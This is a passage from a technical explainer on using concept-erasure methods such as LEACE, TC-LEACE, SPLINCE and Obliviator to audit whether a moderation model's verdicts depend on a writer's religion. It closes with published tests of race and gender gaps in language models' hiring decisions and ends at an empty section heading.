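Nonlinear erasers face the same limit. He and colleagues also prove that if the edited states are statistically independent of religion, any score that ignores religion among like posts must also ignore threats. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, remove nonlinear traces gradually and track how much useful information is lost along the way. They find a smaller loss in the representations of more capable models, which keep features better separated. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*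 (2026) also reports a better trade-off between erasure and preservation than earlier nonlinear methods, without labels for the information to be preserved. Despite these improvements, both methods aim to hide the feature across the whole population. If threats and religion are associated, complete success would still force a choice between losing information about threats and leaving religion detectable among like posts.

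Erasing information about religion across all posts may still leave religion detectable among similar posts, such as those that contain threats, even when religion and threats aren't associated. Suppose a hidden state records only whether exactly one of two things is true: the post contains a threat, or its writer belongs to faith A. If each is true of half the posts, independently of the other, the record alone doesn't help predict the writer's faith. But anyone who also knows whether the post contains a threat can work out with certainty whether the writer belongs to faith A.

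A linear version of this problem arises when a model represents religion along one direction in posts with threats and along another in posts without them. With two religious groups, LEACE removes only one direction, so some linear signal about religion remains in at least one set of posts.

### What overall erasure costs

He and colleagues also derive a formula for the harm that overall erasure does to a linear score for R. They measure the harm as a loss of ranking accuracy, the chance that a randomly chosen post with a threat scores higher than a randomly chosen post without one. An uninformative score has a ranking accuracy of 0.5.

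The loss depends on who wrote the two posts. With the rates above, the usual pair is a threatening post from faith A and a harmless one from faith B, which follows the association. Let Δ be the separation, meaning the difference between the average scores with and without a threat, divided by the standard deviation. If the scores are normal with the same spread in every group, and erasure only shifts the groups against each other, ranking accuracy becomes:

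- Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2) for pairs that follow the association
- Φ((1 + β)Δ/√2) for the reverse pairs
- Φ(Δ/√2), as before, for two posts from the same faith

Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. In the example, Δ is 2 and β is 0.5. Before erasure, ranking accuracy is Φ(1.41), or 0.92, for every kind of pair. After erasure, it falls to 0.76 for pairs that follow the association and rises to 0.98 for pairs that reverse it.

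The gain in accuracy on reverse pairs doesn't offset the loss on pairs that follow the association, because there are few reverse pairs. About 56% of all pairs follow the association, 6% reverse it and the rest come from a single faith, so overall accuracy falls from 0.92 to 0.83. As β approaches 1, accuracy on the pairs that follow the association approaches 0.5.

A tester can use the formula before erasing anything, since it needs only β and the separations in the unedited states. The result is approximate, because a real eraser can also make two posts from the same faith harder to tell apart.

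### Balancing the data

The simplest remedy is to fit the eraser on posts in which threats are equally common in both groups. β is then zero, and the term involving R disappears. In the two-number example, the difference between the group means becomes (0, 1), so mean projection deletes the second number and leaves the first unchanged.

Text swaps produce this balance automatically. If every post appears under each faith, the groups match on threats, repeated contact and every other property of the posts, including those nobody labeled.

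Real profiles are harder to balance. The tester can discard posts until all four combinations of faith and threat are equally common, but the rarest combination limits how many posts remain. In the hospital data that He and colleagues use, for example, only 170 of 19,237 images fall into the rarest combination, so balancing them would leave 680 images. Giving the rare images more weight keeps the rest of the data but makes the result depend heavily on those 170. The tester also has to balance every relevant feature, because posts balanced for threats may still differ between faiths in how often the writer had been asked to stop.

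*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* prepares the hidden states differently. It trains a transformation that makes their features depend less on one another, then applies an existing eraser. This raised accuracy in the group a classifier handles worst by an average of 21.89 points, at a similar level of leakage. The method is less suitable for an audit because the model's later layers, whose weights are fixed, would receive states that the transformation has rearranged for reasons unrelated to religion.

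### Protecting the relevant feature

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) build the protection into the eraser in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. Their method, SPLINCE, makes the group means equal, as LEACE does, but uses a projection that leaves the covariance between the hidden states and R unchanged. This is possible unless the hidden states covary with R and with Z along the same direction.

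Conditional erasure instead changes what the eraser removes. He and colleagues call their version TC-LEACE, for task-conditional LEACE:

*h′* = *h* − Σ^½ *P*_C Σ^−½ (*h* − *μ*)

TC-LEACE uses LEACE's formula with a different projection. *P*_C projects onto the whitened directions of *c*₀ and *c*₁, the signals about religion within each set of like posts. LEACE instead uses the direction of the total signal, which combines *c*₀ and *c*₁ with the part that runs through R. With two faiths and one yes-or-no relevant feature, TC-LEACE removes at most two directions. Fitting it requires posts labeled for both features, but the tester can then apply the same edit to every new post without knowing whether it contains a threat.

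The following table gives the average of the first number in the example, which is the score the rule-abiding model uses, after each method.

| Edit | Threat, faith A | Threat, faith B | No threat, faith A | No threat, faith B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Oracle LEACE | 1.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| LEACE | 1.32 | 1.95 | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| SPLINCE | 1.67 | 3 | −1 | 0.33 |
| TC-LEACE | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

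After SPLINCE, posts with a threat still average 2 across both faiths and posts without one still average 0, as intended. But among posts with a threat, faith B scores 1.33 higher than faith A, compared with 0.64 higher after LEACE. The incompatibility result makes some difference of this kind unavoidable, because SPLINCE both hides religion overall and keeps the signal about threats.

SPLINCE and LEACE also agree on every post's verdict in this example, because SPLINCE only moves LEACE's scores farther from the threshold of 1. He and colleagues found little difference between the two on X-rays, at most 0.009 in ranking accuracy, but they retrained a linear classifier after each edit. A tester leaves the model's later layers unchanged, so the two methods might produce different verdicts in a real model.

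TC-LEACE leaves the rule-abiding model's score untouched, and every verdict stays the same. It has several limits, though:

- Religion remains detectable across the whole set of posts, because threats still hint at it. The check that a new probe can no longer read the religion has to use posts with threats and posts without them separately.
- The guarantee has the same limits as LEACE's: it covers linear predictors and is exact only on the fitting data.
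- Each set of like posts needs enough writers of both faiths. Three yes-or-no relevant features make eight sets, and the eraser may have to remove a direction for each.
- The method trusts the labels for R. If moderators were quicker to see a threat when the writer belonged to faith A, the edit would preserve their bias as though it were information about threats.

When β is small, TC-LEACE has little benefit and may remove one more direction than LEACE. In that case, LEACE fitted on balanced data is the simpler choice.

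### Evidence from X-rays and faces

He and colleagues tested these predictions on image models while studying privacy. In their setting, a hospital shares a model's numerical representations of its X-rays instead of the X-rays themselves. Other researchers may use these representations to detect a collapsed lung, which corresponds to R, but should not learn whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment and corresponds to Z.

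The data came from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a chest tube and 11% of those without one, so β was about 0.77. The table shows ranking accuracy for the main model, RAD-DINO, on new patients.

| | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
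| Chest tube among patients alike in diagnosis, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Chest tube among patients alike in diagnosis, better of linear probe and network | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE lowered the linear probe's performance on collapsed lungs by 0.176, and TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of that loss. Both methods left about the same amount of information about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, which is where removing it matters, so the extra damage from LEACE gave no extra protection there.

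Comparisons between an image with a tube and one without accounted for 73% of LEACE's damage. The formula had predicted a loss of 0.146 from these pairs, and the measured loss was 0.128. The probe had been more accurate on collapsed lungs already treated with a tube than on untreated ones, and LEACE reversed this. In comparisons with images that showed neither a collapsed lung nor a tube, its accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.61 on treated lungs and from 0.89 to 0.81 on untreated ones.

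Some of that loss may be desirable, because classifiers are known to detect collapsed lungs by spotting the tube, a shortcut that fails for untreated patients. But TC-LEACE also scored higher than LEACE (0.854 to 0.808) on images without a tube, where the shortcut can't help.

The experiment includes a real counterpart of the rule-abiding decider. He and colleagues tried a published privacy method that, much like oracle LEACE, uses regression to subtract what the chest-tube label predicts about each image. After the subtraction, a neural network's ranking accuracy at detecting the tube among patients with the same diagnosis rose from 0.877 to 0.944. In the two other models they tested, it rose by 0.066 and 0.142.

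They then used four image models and 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, from a collection of celebrity photographs. The absolute value of β ranged from 0 to 0.684. Comparisons between images that differed in the erased attribute accounted for 76% to 80% of the linear probe's loss of ranking accuracy after LEACE. These comparisons contributed 0.011 to 0.014 to the loss on average, and 0.031 to 0.039 in the third of attribute pairs with the strongest associations. Predictions of this contribution made before erasure were off by only about 0.003.

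TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of this contribution in the third of attribute pairs with the strongest associations. It made almost no difference in the middle third, and did very slightly worse than LEACE in the third with the weakest associations. Averaged over all 85 pairs, the improvement was not significant on the test that He and colleagues had fixed in advance, after they corrected for running twelve tests. Conditional erasure has so far shown a benefit only where the association is strong.

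None of these models was ruling on cases. He and colleagues trained new probes on the edited numbers, which measures how much information such probes could still extract. A test of rulings instead runs the model's own later layers, which cannot adapt to the edit. The X-ray result rests on a single pair of features, with about 34 images per test set in the rarest combination.

Erasure did less damage in a text experiment in *LEACE*. The paper erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and measured how well a classifier could still predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical difference between men and women in how often the classifier predicted their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. This measure compares people in the same profession, so overall erasure made the treatment of like cases more equal. The result differs from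 the example of the rule-abiding decider because this classifier had depended on gender within professions before the edit. Refitting the classifier to the edited representations raised accuracy to 78.1%, but it also brought the difference between men and women back up to 0.158.

### Checking an edit for damage

An auditor should start by reporting β for every relevant feature in the data used to fit the eraser, and the damage the formula predicts. If β is near zero for all of them, the term involving R is too small to matter.

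The next check is a probe for R, trained afresh after the edit and scored on new posts, like the probe for religion. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* offers a convenient measure:

damage = 1 − (probe's score for R after erasure) / (probe's score for R before erasure)

The score is how much lower the probe's prediction error is than that of the best constant guess. If a probe for threats improves on the guess by 0.40 before religion is erased and by 0.30 afterwards, the damage is 25%. Repeated contact needs its own probe, and so do requests to stop.

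Even if the new probe does well, the auditor should check the edited moderation model's accuracy on clear cases. The auditor trained the probe on the edited states, but the model has had no such training, so the probe may detect a threat from information that the model's later layers can't use. The auditor should report accuracy separately for clear cases that depend on a threat and those that depend on repeated contact, since an edit might damage information about only one of them. Checking for a fall in general ability, as Karvonen and Marks did in their hiring study, is too coarse to replace this test.

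Clear cases can also miss the damage. The rule-abiding decider gave the right verdict on every clear case after the edit, because a shift of 0.5 can reverse only scores between 0.5 and 1.5. The fault becomes visible when the auditor splits the results by both R and Z. These are the shares of posts that the decider removed:

| | Threat, faith A | Threat, faith B | No threat, faith A | No threat, faith B |
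|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 84% | 84% | 16% | 16% |
| After oracle LEACE | 69% | 93% | 7% | 31% |

Before the edit, the two faiths fared equally among posts with a threat and among posts without one. After it, faith B fared 24 points worse in both groups. If the model had been harsher on faith A because of religion, there would have been a gap between the faiths on comparable posts before the edit, and the edit would have narrowed it.

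The split needs enough posts to be informative. With the rates in the example, a sample of 400 posts contains only 50 threats by writers of faith B, and a removal rate of 84% among 50 posts is uncertain by about 10 points either way. The split also depends on how finely the labels describe R. If threats by writers of faith A tend to be more severe and the label records only whether a threat is present, a model that correctly weighs severity will seem to treat equivalent posts differently. Auditors can reduce this problem by grading threats by severity, or by having moderators who cannot see the writer's religion decide which posts are equivalent.

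## What a changed or an unchanged verdict shows

Even after the auditor has run the controls and checked for damage, neither a changed nor an unchanged verdict proves whether the model uses the writer's religion, because more than one explanation can fit either result.

### Explanations for an unchanged verdict

If erasure leaves the verdicts as they were, the auditor should consider these explanations:

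- The model does not use the writer's religion on these posts. If so, a text swap should change no more verdicts than a repeated run does.
- Religion survived in a form that linear predictors can't detect. A small neural network trained on the edited states may find it.
- Religion survived at another word position, or a later layer worked it out again. New probes at later layers and other positions can show this.
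- The model read about the religion again. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer and then process that reasoning as new text. If the reasoning mentions that the writer is Catholic, an edit that covered only the original post doesn't touch the new mention. The auditor can search the reasoning for such mentions and keep the edit running while the model writes.
- The sample was too small, or its posts too clear, to show an effect. A wide confidence interval around the change in the gap is a warning of this.

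The text swap is the most useful of these checks because it works no matter where or how the model stores the religion. If swapping the religion changes verdicts and erasing it doesn't, the eraser has probably missed some of the stored information. If neither changes them, two methods with different weaknesses have given the same result.

### What linear erasure can leave behind

Suppose each hidden state consists of two numbers. Faith A's posts are split evenly between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and faith B's between (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups have the mean (0, 0), so linear guardedness already holds and LEACE has nothing to remove. But the product of the two numbers is 1 for faith A's posts and −1 for faith B's, so a predictor that can multiply identifies the faith without error.

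The model's own later layers can do something similar. A common operation in neural networks replaces negative numbers with zero. If a layer applies this operation to the sum of the two numbers and to the negative of that sum, then adds the results, it gets 2 for faith A and 0 for faith B. A linear probe can then recover the faith, and the verdict margin can depend on it, even though the eraser met its guarantee.

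Equal average margins don't guarantee equal verdicts either. If the model removes a post when its two numbers add up to more than 1, it removes half of faith A's posts and none of faith B's.

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, work out when a guarantee about hidden states carries over to the decisions a linear classifier makes from them. They define one version of guardedness by loss and another by accuracy. The difference matters because a predictor that always gives the correct answer a probability just above one half is right every time, but its loss is almost as high as that of a coin toss.

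The accuracy version provides a bound that an auditor can use. Suppose the two faiths are equally common, and no linear classifier identifies the faith with an accuracy above ½ + *ε*. Then for any two-way verdict that depends linearly on the edited states:

gap in removal rates ≤ 2*ε*

A guess of the faith based on the verdict is right with probability ½ + gap/2. The verdict is itself a linear classifier, so this guess can't be right more often than the best linear classifier. If the best one reaches 51%, the gap is at most 2 percentage points. In the example with four posts, the best one gets three out of four right, so *ε* is 0.25 and the bound is 50 points, equal to the gap.

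The bound applies only when every step between the edit and the verdict is linear, which limits it to edits at the very end of the model. It also covers the gap across all posts, so it doesn't show that the model treats similar posts alike. A trained probe may be less accurate than the best possible one, because training minimises loss rather than the number of errors.

With more than two possible decisions, the protection can fail completely. Suppose a platform can remove a post, hide it, label it or keep it, and the model chooses the action with the highest of these scores, where *x* and *y* are the two numbers:

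- remove: *x* + *y*
- hide: −*x* + *y*
- label: −*x* − *y*
- keep: *x* − *y*

The model removes or labels every post from faith A, and hides or keeps every post from faith B. Each score is linear and averages zero for both faiths, but choosing the highest score is not linear, so the chosen action reveals the faith.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on BERT's representations of short biographies after using R-LACE to remove gender. They trained classifiers to leak gender through their labels. Some information got through with two labels, and with four to eight the labels revealed gender almost perfectly. Ordinary classifiers trained to choose between two professions leaked much less than the two-label classifiers trained to do so. The experiment therefore shows what a classifier could do with the remaining information, but an auditor still has to find out what the moderation model does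 with it. A platform that offers several actions should compare how often each faith receives each one.

### Erasers that target nonlinear traces

One way to remove nonlinear traces is to add more numbers to each hidden state before erasing. In the example with four posts, the third number could be the product of the first two. Its mean is 1 for faith A and −1 for faith B, so a linear eraser can now remove this difference. Kernel methods extend this idea to a very large set of combinations of the original numbers, using a formula for the similarity between two states instead of computing each combination.

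This protects against predictors that are linear in the chosen combinations. Akbari and colleagues point out that a predictor can combine the same numbers nonlinearly and still recover the feature. Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023) found in *Shielded Representations* that a kernel method used to remove gender associations from word vectors hid hardly anything from a nonlinear classifier. Their own method trains a small neural network to predict the feature, moves each vector to where the network is undecided, and repeats the process with a new network. With a linear classifier instead of the network, their method would be INLP.

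The table shows how accurately new classifiers could then identify the gender association. The last column measures damage to the vectors, using the correlation between their similarities for pairs of words and people's similarity ratings for the same pairs.

| Method | Linear classifier | Nonlinear classifier | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0.400 |
| INLP | 55% | 94% | 0.389 |
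| R-LACE | 54% | 93% | 0.389 |
| Kernel method | 60% | 96% | 0.393 |
| Iterative gradient-based projection | 57% | 70% | 0.387 |

The stronger removal did almost no additional damage on this measure, but it was still incomplete, and these were fixed vectors for single words. A hidden state in a language model also encodes the context, so erasure could remove more information.

Akbari and colleagues designed their eraser, Obliviator, to handle a wider class of predictors. It measures dependence by adding up the squared covariances between functions of the hidden state and functions of the feature. With suitable kernels, this sum is zero only when the state and the feature are statistically independent. Obliviator trains a network to reduce this dependence while keeping the network's output dependent on the original state and, if labels are available, on the task. It then rearranges the output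 to make the useful information easier to preserve in the next round.

In tests on BERT, Obliviator reduced nonlinear classifiers' accuracy to about that of always guessing the more common group. The best competing methods left it 8 to 14 percentage points higher. The amount of useful information lost in the process varied. When the researchers supplied profession labels, Obliviator removed gender from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's representations of biographies with only a mild loss of accuracy in predicting professions. On GPT-2's representations, two older nonlinear erasers reduced that accuracy almost to chance. The loss also grew when the researchers made one dialect more common in happy posts and the other in sad ones, as an auditor would expect from the association β. The guarantees in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* assume that the feature is independent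 of everything worth keeping, so they don't cover this situation.

Obliviator's more basic drawback for an auditor is that it outputs a new set of numbers, which a classifier can be trained on but a moderation model's existing layers can't use. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* uses a second network to rebuild a state in the original format from the erased state and any chosen value of the feature. The auditor could rebuild the state for every post with the same faith and pass the results to the later layers.

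*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) describes another reversible method, which learns a separate transformation for each group so that all groups end up with the same distribution. It first aligns the groups' medians, then alternates between rotating the space and reshaping the values along each axis until they follow a bell curve. Anyone who knows the group can reverse its transformation to recover the original state, and in theory the method loses only the feature. An auditor can apply faith A's transformation to the state of a faith A post and then reverse faith B's, which produces a state like those of faith B's posts.

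In practice, the method first has to predict which group a hidden state belongs to, and mistakes leave the groups imperfectly matched. It also makes the groups' whole distributions equal, which is a problem if threats are more common in one group. Suppose 75% of faith A's posts and 25% of faith B's contain a threat, and the hidden states separate threats cleanly. The method then has to move at least half of faith A's posts from the threat region to the harmless region to match faith B's distribution.

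A nonlinear eraser is a reasonable second step when a text swap changes verdicts but linear erasure doesn't, and a neural network can still detect religion in the edited states. The auditor should fit the eraser on balanced data and repeat all the checks for damage.

### How later layers make up for an edit

A model can use a feature and still give the same verdict after an edit if it has more than one way to obtain the feature. Suppose the writer's profile says that he is Catholic and sings in a church choir. Layer 10 represents the stated religion as 1. Layer 20 infers religion from the choir and also represents it as 1. A later layer adds 0.6 times the larger of the two numbers to the verdict margin, so erasing religion only at layer 10 leaves the margin unchanged.

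If the auditor erases religion at layer 10 by setting the first number to zero, the larger number is still 1 and the margin doesn't change. Erasing it only at layer 20 would fail for the same reason if the value from layer 10 travelled by a separate path. The auditor can detect the 0.6 only by removing both numbers. An auditor who edits one layer at a time may therefore find no effect at any layer, even though the verdict depends on religion.

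Compensation can also be partial. If the choir had produced a value of only 0.5, erasing the stated religion would lower the margin by 0.3, and the auditor would underestimate the effect by half.

Many language models also rescale each hidden state to a standard length before a layer processes it. Suppose a state of (4, 3) has length 5, with the first number recording a threat and the second the writer's religion. Deleting the second number leaves (4, 0), and rescaling to length 5 gives (5, 0), which increases the number for the threat by a quarter. The effect of deleting one direction is usually much smaller in a state with thousands of numbers, but it can still matter when the margin is close to zero. Rescaling could therefore hide a real effect of religion or create a false one. A random edit that removes the same amount of length shows how much rescaling contributes.

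To detect compensation, the auditor can train new probes at each layer after the edited one. If religion is undetectable at layer 11 but detectable at layer 20, the layers in between have restored it. Concept scrubbing removes it at every layer. If the text swap still changes verdicts after scrubbing, the most likely explanation is a nonlinear trace, but the auditor should also check that the model isn't reacting to an odd profile created by the swap.

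### Explanations for a changed verdict

A changed verdict has its own set of explanations:

- The model used the writer's religion. Erasure should then narrow the gap on matched pairs by more than random edits do.
- The eraser removed a relevant feature that went along with religion. If so, most of the change should disappear when the auditor fits the eraser on balanced data or uses conditional erasure.
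- The edit produced a hidden state unlike any that the model normally meets. Verdicts on clear cases may then change too, and the result may depend on the value to which the auditor moved the states.

More than one of these can be true of the same audit, so how much of the change remains after each check matters as much as whether any remains.

### When a probe learns the wrong feature

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that a probe tends to use features correlated with the one it is meant to find. Their proof covers a case in which the intended feature alone is enough to classify every example correctly, so the extra features cannot make the probe more accurate.

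Four posts illustrate the proof. The first number in each hidden state records how threatening the post is, and the second records the writer's religion. Faith A's posts are at (1, 1) and (−1, 3), and faith B's are at (−1, −1) and (1, −3). A boundary based on the second number alone separates the faiths, and the nearest posts are 1 away from it. A boundary that weights both numbers equally also separates them, and all four posts are about 1.41 away from it. A classifier trained to leave the widest possible gap therefore uses the threat number as well, although this doesn't make it more accurate.

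INLP then removes the direction (1, 1). The threatening post at (1, 1) and the harmless post at (−1, −1) both move to (0, 0), so a model that decides by the first number can no longer distinguish them. A second round moves all four posts to (0, 0). Erasing religion has left the model unable to apply the rule, even though the model never used religion.

Kumar and colleagues confirmed that this happens in trained models. They trained classifiers only on examples with the same value of a concept, so the classifiers had no reason to use it. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicted another, and the concept was the presence of negative words such as "never". They then used INLP to remove the concept and left the classifier unchanged. Whenever the concept was correlated with the correct answer in the data given to INLP, the classifier's accuracy eventually dropped to chance. On two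 sets of tweets, where the concepts were the writer's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%.

Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In a synthetic dataset where the concept matched the correct answer in 80% of examples, accuracy began to drop after some rounds of erasure. At that point, changing the concept in the text shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25%, more than before the erasure. INLP had made a fair classifier depend on the concept. A researcher using amnesic probing would have taken the fall in accuracy as evidence that the original classifier used the concept, and passing the random-direction control would not rule out this mistake.

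LEACE avoids part of the problem. In the example with four posts, the group means are (0, 2) and (0, −2), which differ only in the number for religion. LEACE therefore leaves the threat number unchanged, along with every verdict based on it. Kumar and colleagues did not test LEACE, which came out the following year. They conjecture that other methods based on probing classifiers would fail similarly, but LEACE doesn't train one.

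A decider that follows the rule can still fail the test, as the earlier example showed. This objection applies to LEACE to the extent that the relevant and irrelevant features are associated in the data used to fit it. Balancing the data or conditioning on the relevant feature answers that part of the objection.

Kumar and colleagues recommend checking that an eraser does not cause a classifier to use a feature it did not use before. An auditor can adapt this check by training a simple classifier to reproduce moderators' verdicts from the hidden states of posts by writers of one faith, then confirming on matched pairs that it treats the faiths alike. The auditor then applies the eraser. If the classifier now gives different verdicts to the two posts in a pair, the eraser is creating the unequal treatment, and a similar change in the moderation model's verdicts proves nothing about the model.

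### When the edited state is unfamiliar

Affine concept editing avoids the most unfamiliar states by moving activations to a chosen value instead of zero, but even the midpoint between two groups can be far from the values that posts normally have. Suppose faith A's posts average 1 along the direction for religion, faith B's average −1, and each group has a standard deviation of 0.2. The midpoint is five standard deviations from both averages. The later layers may never have processed a post there, and their response might have nothing to do with religion.

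The auditor can repeat the test with two other targets, moving every post first to faith A's average and then to faith B's. Both are ordinary values, although they may still be unusual in combination with the rest of a particular post. If the gap closes at all three targets, the strangeness of the midpoint is unlikely to be the reason. If it closes only at the midpoint, the auditor should not attribute the change to religion.

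The auditor can also check directly whether the edited states are unusual, by comparing the distance from each one to the nearest unedited states with the usual distance between unedited states. If some edited states fall far outside the normal range, a changed verdict is hard to interpret, particularly if the posts that produced those states are the ones whose verdicts changed.

### Erasure against known answers

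In an ordinary audit, nobody knows how much the verdict depends on religion, so nobody can tell whether erasure gave the right answer. Researchers have built benchmarks that provide a reference answer by changing one concept in a text, running the model on both versions and recording the difference in its output. They then check how well an explanation method predicts that difference without using the changed text.

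CEBaB, which Abraham and colleagues published in 2022, did this with restaurant reviews. People rewrote each review to change one of four concepts, and the model predicted the reviewer's sentiment. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) reports that many popular explanation methods were poor at estimating how these changes affected the prediction, and often did no better than finding a similar review in which the concept had the other value. Toker and colleagues consider CEBaB too simple for current models, and object that a rewritten review reflects an annotator's idea of the change rather than the process that produced the original.

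LIBERTy replaces the annotators with a process its authors control. They write equations that determine each concept from other concepts and random noise, then have GPT-4o turn the resulting values into a text. To create the second version, they change one concept, recalculate everything that depends on it, keep the noise the same and have GPT-4o write the text again. Both versions follow the same outline and include the same invented details about the text's fictional author, so they tell similar stories.

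The benchmark has three tasks: predicting whether a nurse will experience violence at work, identifying a disease from a forum post about symptoms, and rating a job applicant's personal statement. Together they contain 3,247 pairs of texts of around 300 words each. The authors tested five models, three of which they had trained on the tasks.

They scored each explanation method in two ways. Error distance measures how far the estimated effect is from the reference effect, so lower is better. Order-faithfulness measures how often the method correctly ranks two changes by their effects on the same text, so higher is better, and random guesses would be right about half the time. The table shows the results for disease detection, the only task on which they ran LEACE.

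| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Finding similar texts with a model trained on the task | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Finding texts with similar predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Finding similar texts with a general sentence model | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Having a language model rewrite the text | 0.67 | 0.36 |

LEACE's rankings were slightly worse than guesses. It did better at identifying which symptoms mattered most across the whole dataset. For the DeBERTa model, it found two of the three most influential symptoms, while matching with a model trained on the task found all three.

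The comparison has several weaknesses. It covers only three models for LEACE but averages most other methods over five. About 500 texts were set aside for fitting each explanation method, but DeBERTa's hidden states have 768 numbers, and those of Qwen-2.5, on which LEACE did worst, have 1,536, so there is too little data to estimate a full covariance matrix without some correction. The scoring also measures LEACE against a larger change than it makes. If half of the posts mention a headache, LEACE moves a post that mentions one only halfway towards those that don't, on average. In a linear model, the estimated effect would be half the true effect even if the erasure were perfect.

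LIBERTy's reference answers also aren't always the ones an auditor needs. In one pair of texts, changing a nurse's gender from male to female also moves her from psychiatry to intensive care, because gender affects the department in the equations, and the reference effect includes both changes. An auditor testing the harassment rule needs to know what happens when the writer's religion changes and the facts that the rule makes relevant stay the same.

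Despite these reservations, the result is a reason not to use erasure to explain individual verdicts. If erasure reverses the verdict on the cooking-video post, an auditor can't conclude that the writer's religion decided it. Averages over many matched pairs are safer, and the auditor can check them against a text swap.

Having a language model rewrite the text was the best method on CEBaB but one of the worst on LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues suggest that this worked well on CEBaB because the model's rewrites resembled the way people had edited the reviews. An auditor who uses a model to write text swaps should therefore check that each swap changes the religion and leaves the relevant facts alone.

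### Features that have no "absent" value

Toker and colleagues limited LEACE to disease detection because a symptom, such as a headache, can be absent from a post. A person's gender or occupation is always one thing or another, so they considered erasing it not well defined. The same objection applies to religion. Even "no religion" is a position that a model may treat differently from the others, so using it as a neutral baseline would be wrong.

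The objection is sound if the auditor wants to know what the verdict would have been without any religion. But the test is meant to show whether a difference in religion makes a difference to the verdict, so the auditor only has to give every writer the same value for religion and see whether the difference in verdicts goes away. LEACE already does this by moving all groups to a shared average, and it doesn't treat zero as the absence of religion.

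In symbols, suppose the verdict margin is *s* + *bz*, where *s* depends on the post, *z* is the value that represents the writer's religion, and *b* is how much the model uses it. For a matched pair with values *z*₁ and *z*₂, the margins differ by:

*b*(*z*₁ − *z*₂)

Setting both values to any number *c* makes the difference zero. The choice of *c* affects how many posts the model removes, but not how much the difference shrinks.

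Saillenfest generalizes this idea. In the ideal version of *MUtE*, erasure moves a hidden state and its counterpart for another group to exactly the same point. That point represents what the two have in common, and it need not mean "no religion".

This reply doesn't justify claims about single posts, because the verdict on a borderline post can depend on the target, and no target gives the verdict "without religion". The margin in a real model also isn't linear, so the gap may close by different amounts at different targets. An auditor who wants to estimate the effect of a particular change, such as from Catholic to Sikh, should shift the states from one group's average to the other's instead of erasing the concept.

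### From results to conclusions

The table applies when the auditor uses matched pairs, random edits and enough posts to give a narrow confidence interval. "Gap" means the difference in removal rates between two versions of the same posts.

| Pattern of results | What the auditor may conclude |
|---|---|
| The text swap shows no gap, erasure changes no more verdicts than random edits, and neither linear nor nonlinear probes find religion afterwards | These posts give no sign that the verdict depends on religion. The confidence interval limits how large a missed gap could be |
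| The text swap shows a gap, erasure leaves it, and probes find religion at a later layer or another position | The verdict depends on the stated religion. The edit was too narrow to test where the dependence arises |
| The text swap shows a gap, erasure leaves it, and only a nonlinear probe finds religion | The verdict depends on the stated religion, and the model may be using a nonlinear trace. A nonlinear eraser can test this |
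| Erasure narrows the gap at every target value, random edits don't, and information about relevant features is intact | The verdicts depended on linearly readable information about religion at the edited layers |
| Overall erasure changes verdicts, but conditional erasure or an eraser fitted on balanced data doesn't | The change probably came from losing a relevant feature. It is not evidence that the model used religion |
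| There is no gap before erasure and a gap afterwards | The edit created the unequal treatment |
| Many verdicts change, but the gap stays the same overall and for each kind of post | The edit made the model stricter or more lenient. It gives no evidence of unequal treatment |
| Verdicts on clear cases change, or the gap closes at only one target value | The edited states may be too unfamiliar to interpret. The auditor should change the edit and repeat the test |

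## Published tests on hiring, scoring and other decisions

Karvonen and Marks carried out most steps of the test on language models. Each model read a résumé and decided whether the applicant should get an interview. The irrelevant features were race (Black or white) and gender (male or female).

The study compared versions of 111 real résumés from people in information technology, changing only the names and pronouns. Every prompt also included one of four written instructions not to let race or gender affect the verdict. One of the four ruled out favouring historically disadvantaged groups as well as discriminating against them.

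### Gaps that appear in realistic prompts

With short prompts, the gap in interview rates between Black and white applicants was at most about 2 percentage points in each of the four open-weight models. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of company culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B grew to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap was 12 points when averaged over the four statements against bias, and the gap reached 15 points for some combinations of model, company and statement.

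Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. Adding a request for brief reasoning before the answer eliminated the gaps in the three commercial models, but the gaps returned when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only applicants in the top 10%.

Whenever the added details produced a gap, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was the cause, but deleting it left the gaps about the same size. They also found gaps in the same direction with text from Palantir, a software company, and the cause remains unexplained.

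This may be partly because the realistic prompts made more cases borderline. With short prompts, the open-weight models accepted between 86% and 95% of applicants, so a name could change few verdicts. With realistic prompts, Mistral accepted only 40%. Comparing verdict margins under both kinds of prompt would help separate this effect from any bias that the added text caused.

### What the edit changed

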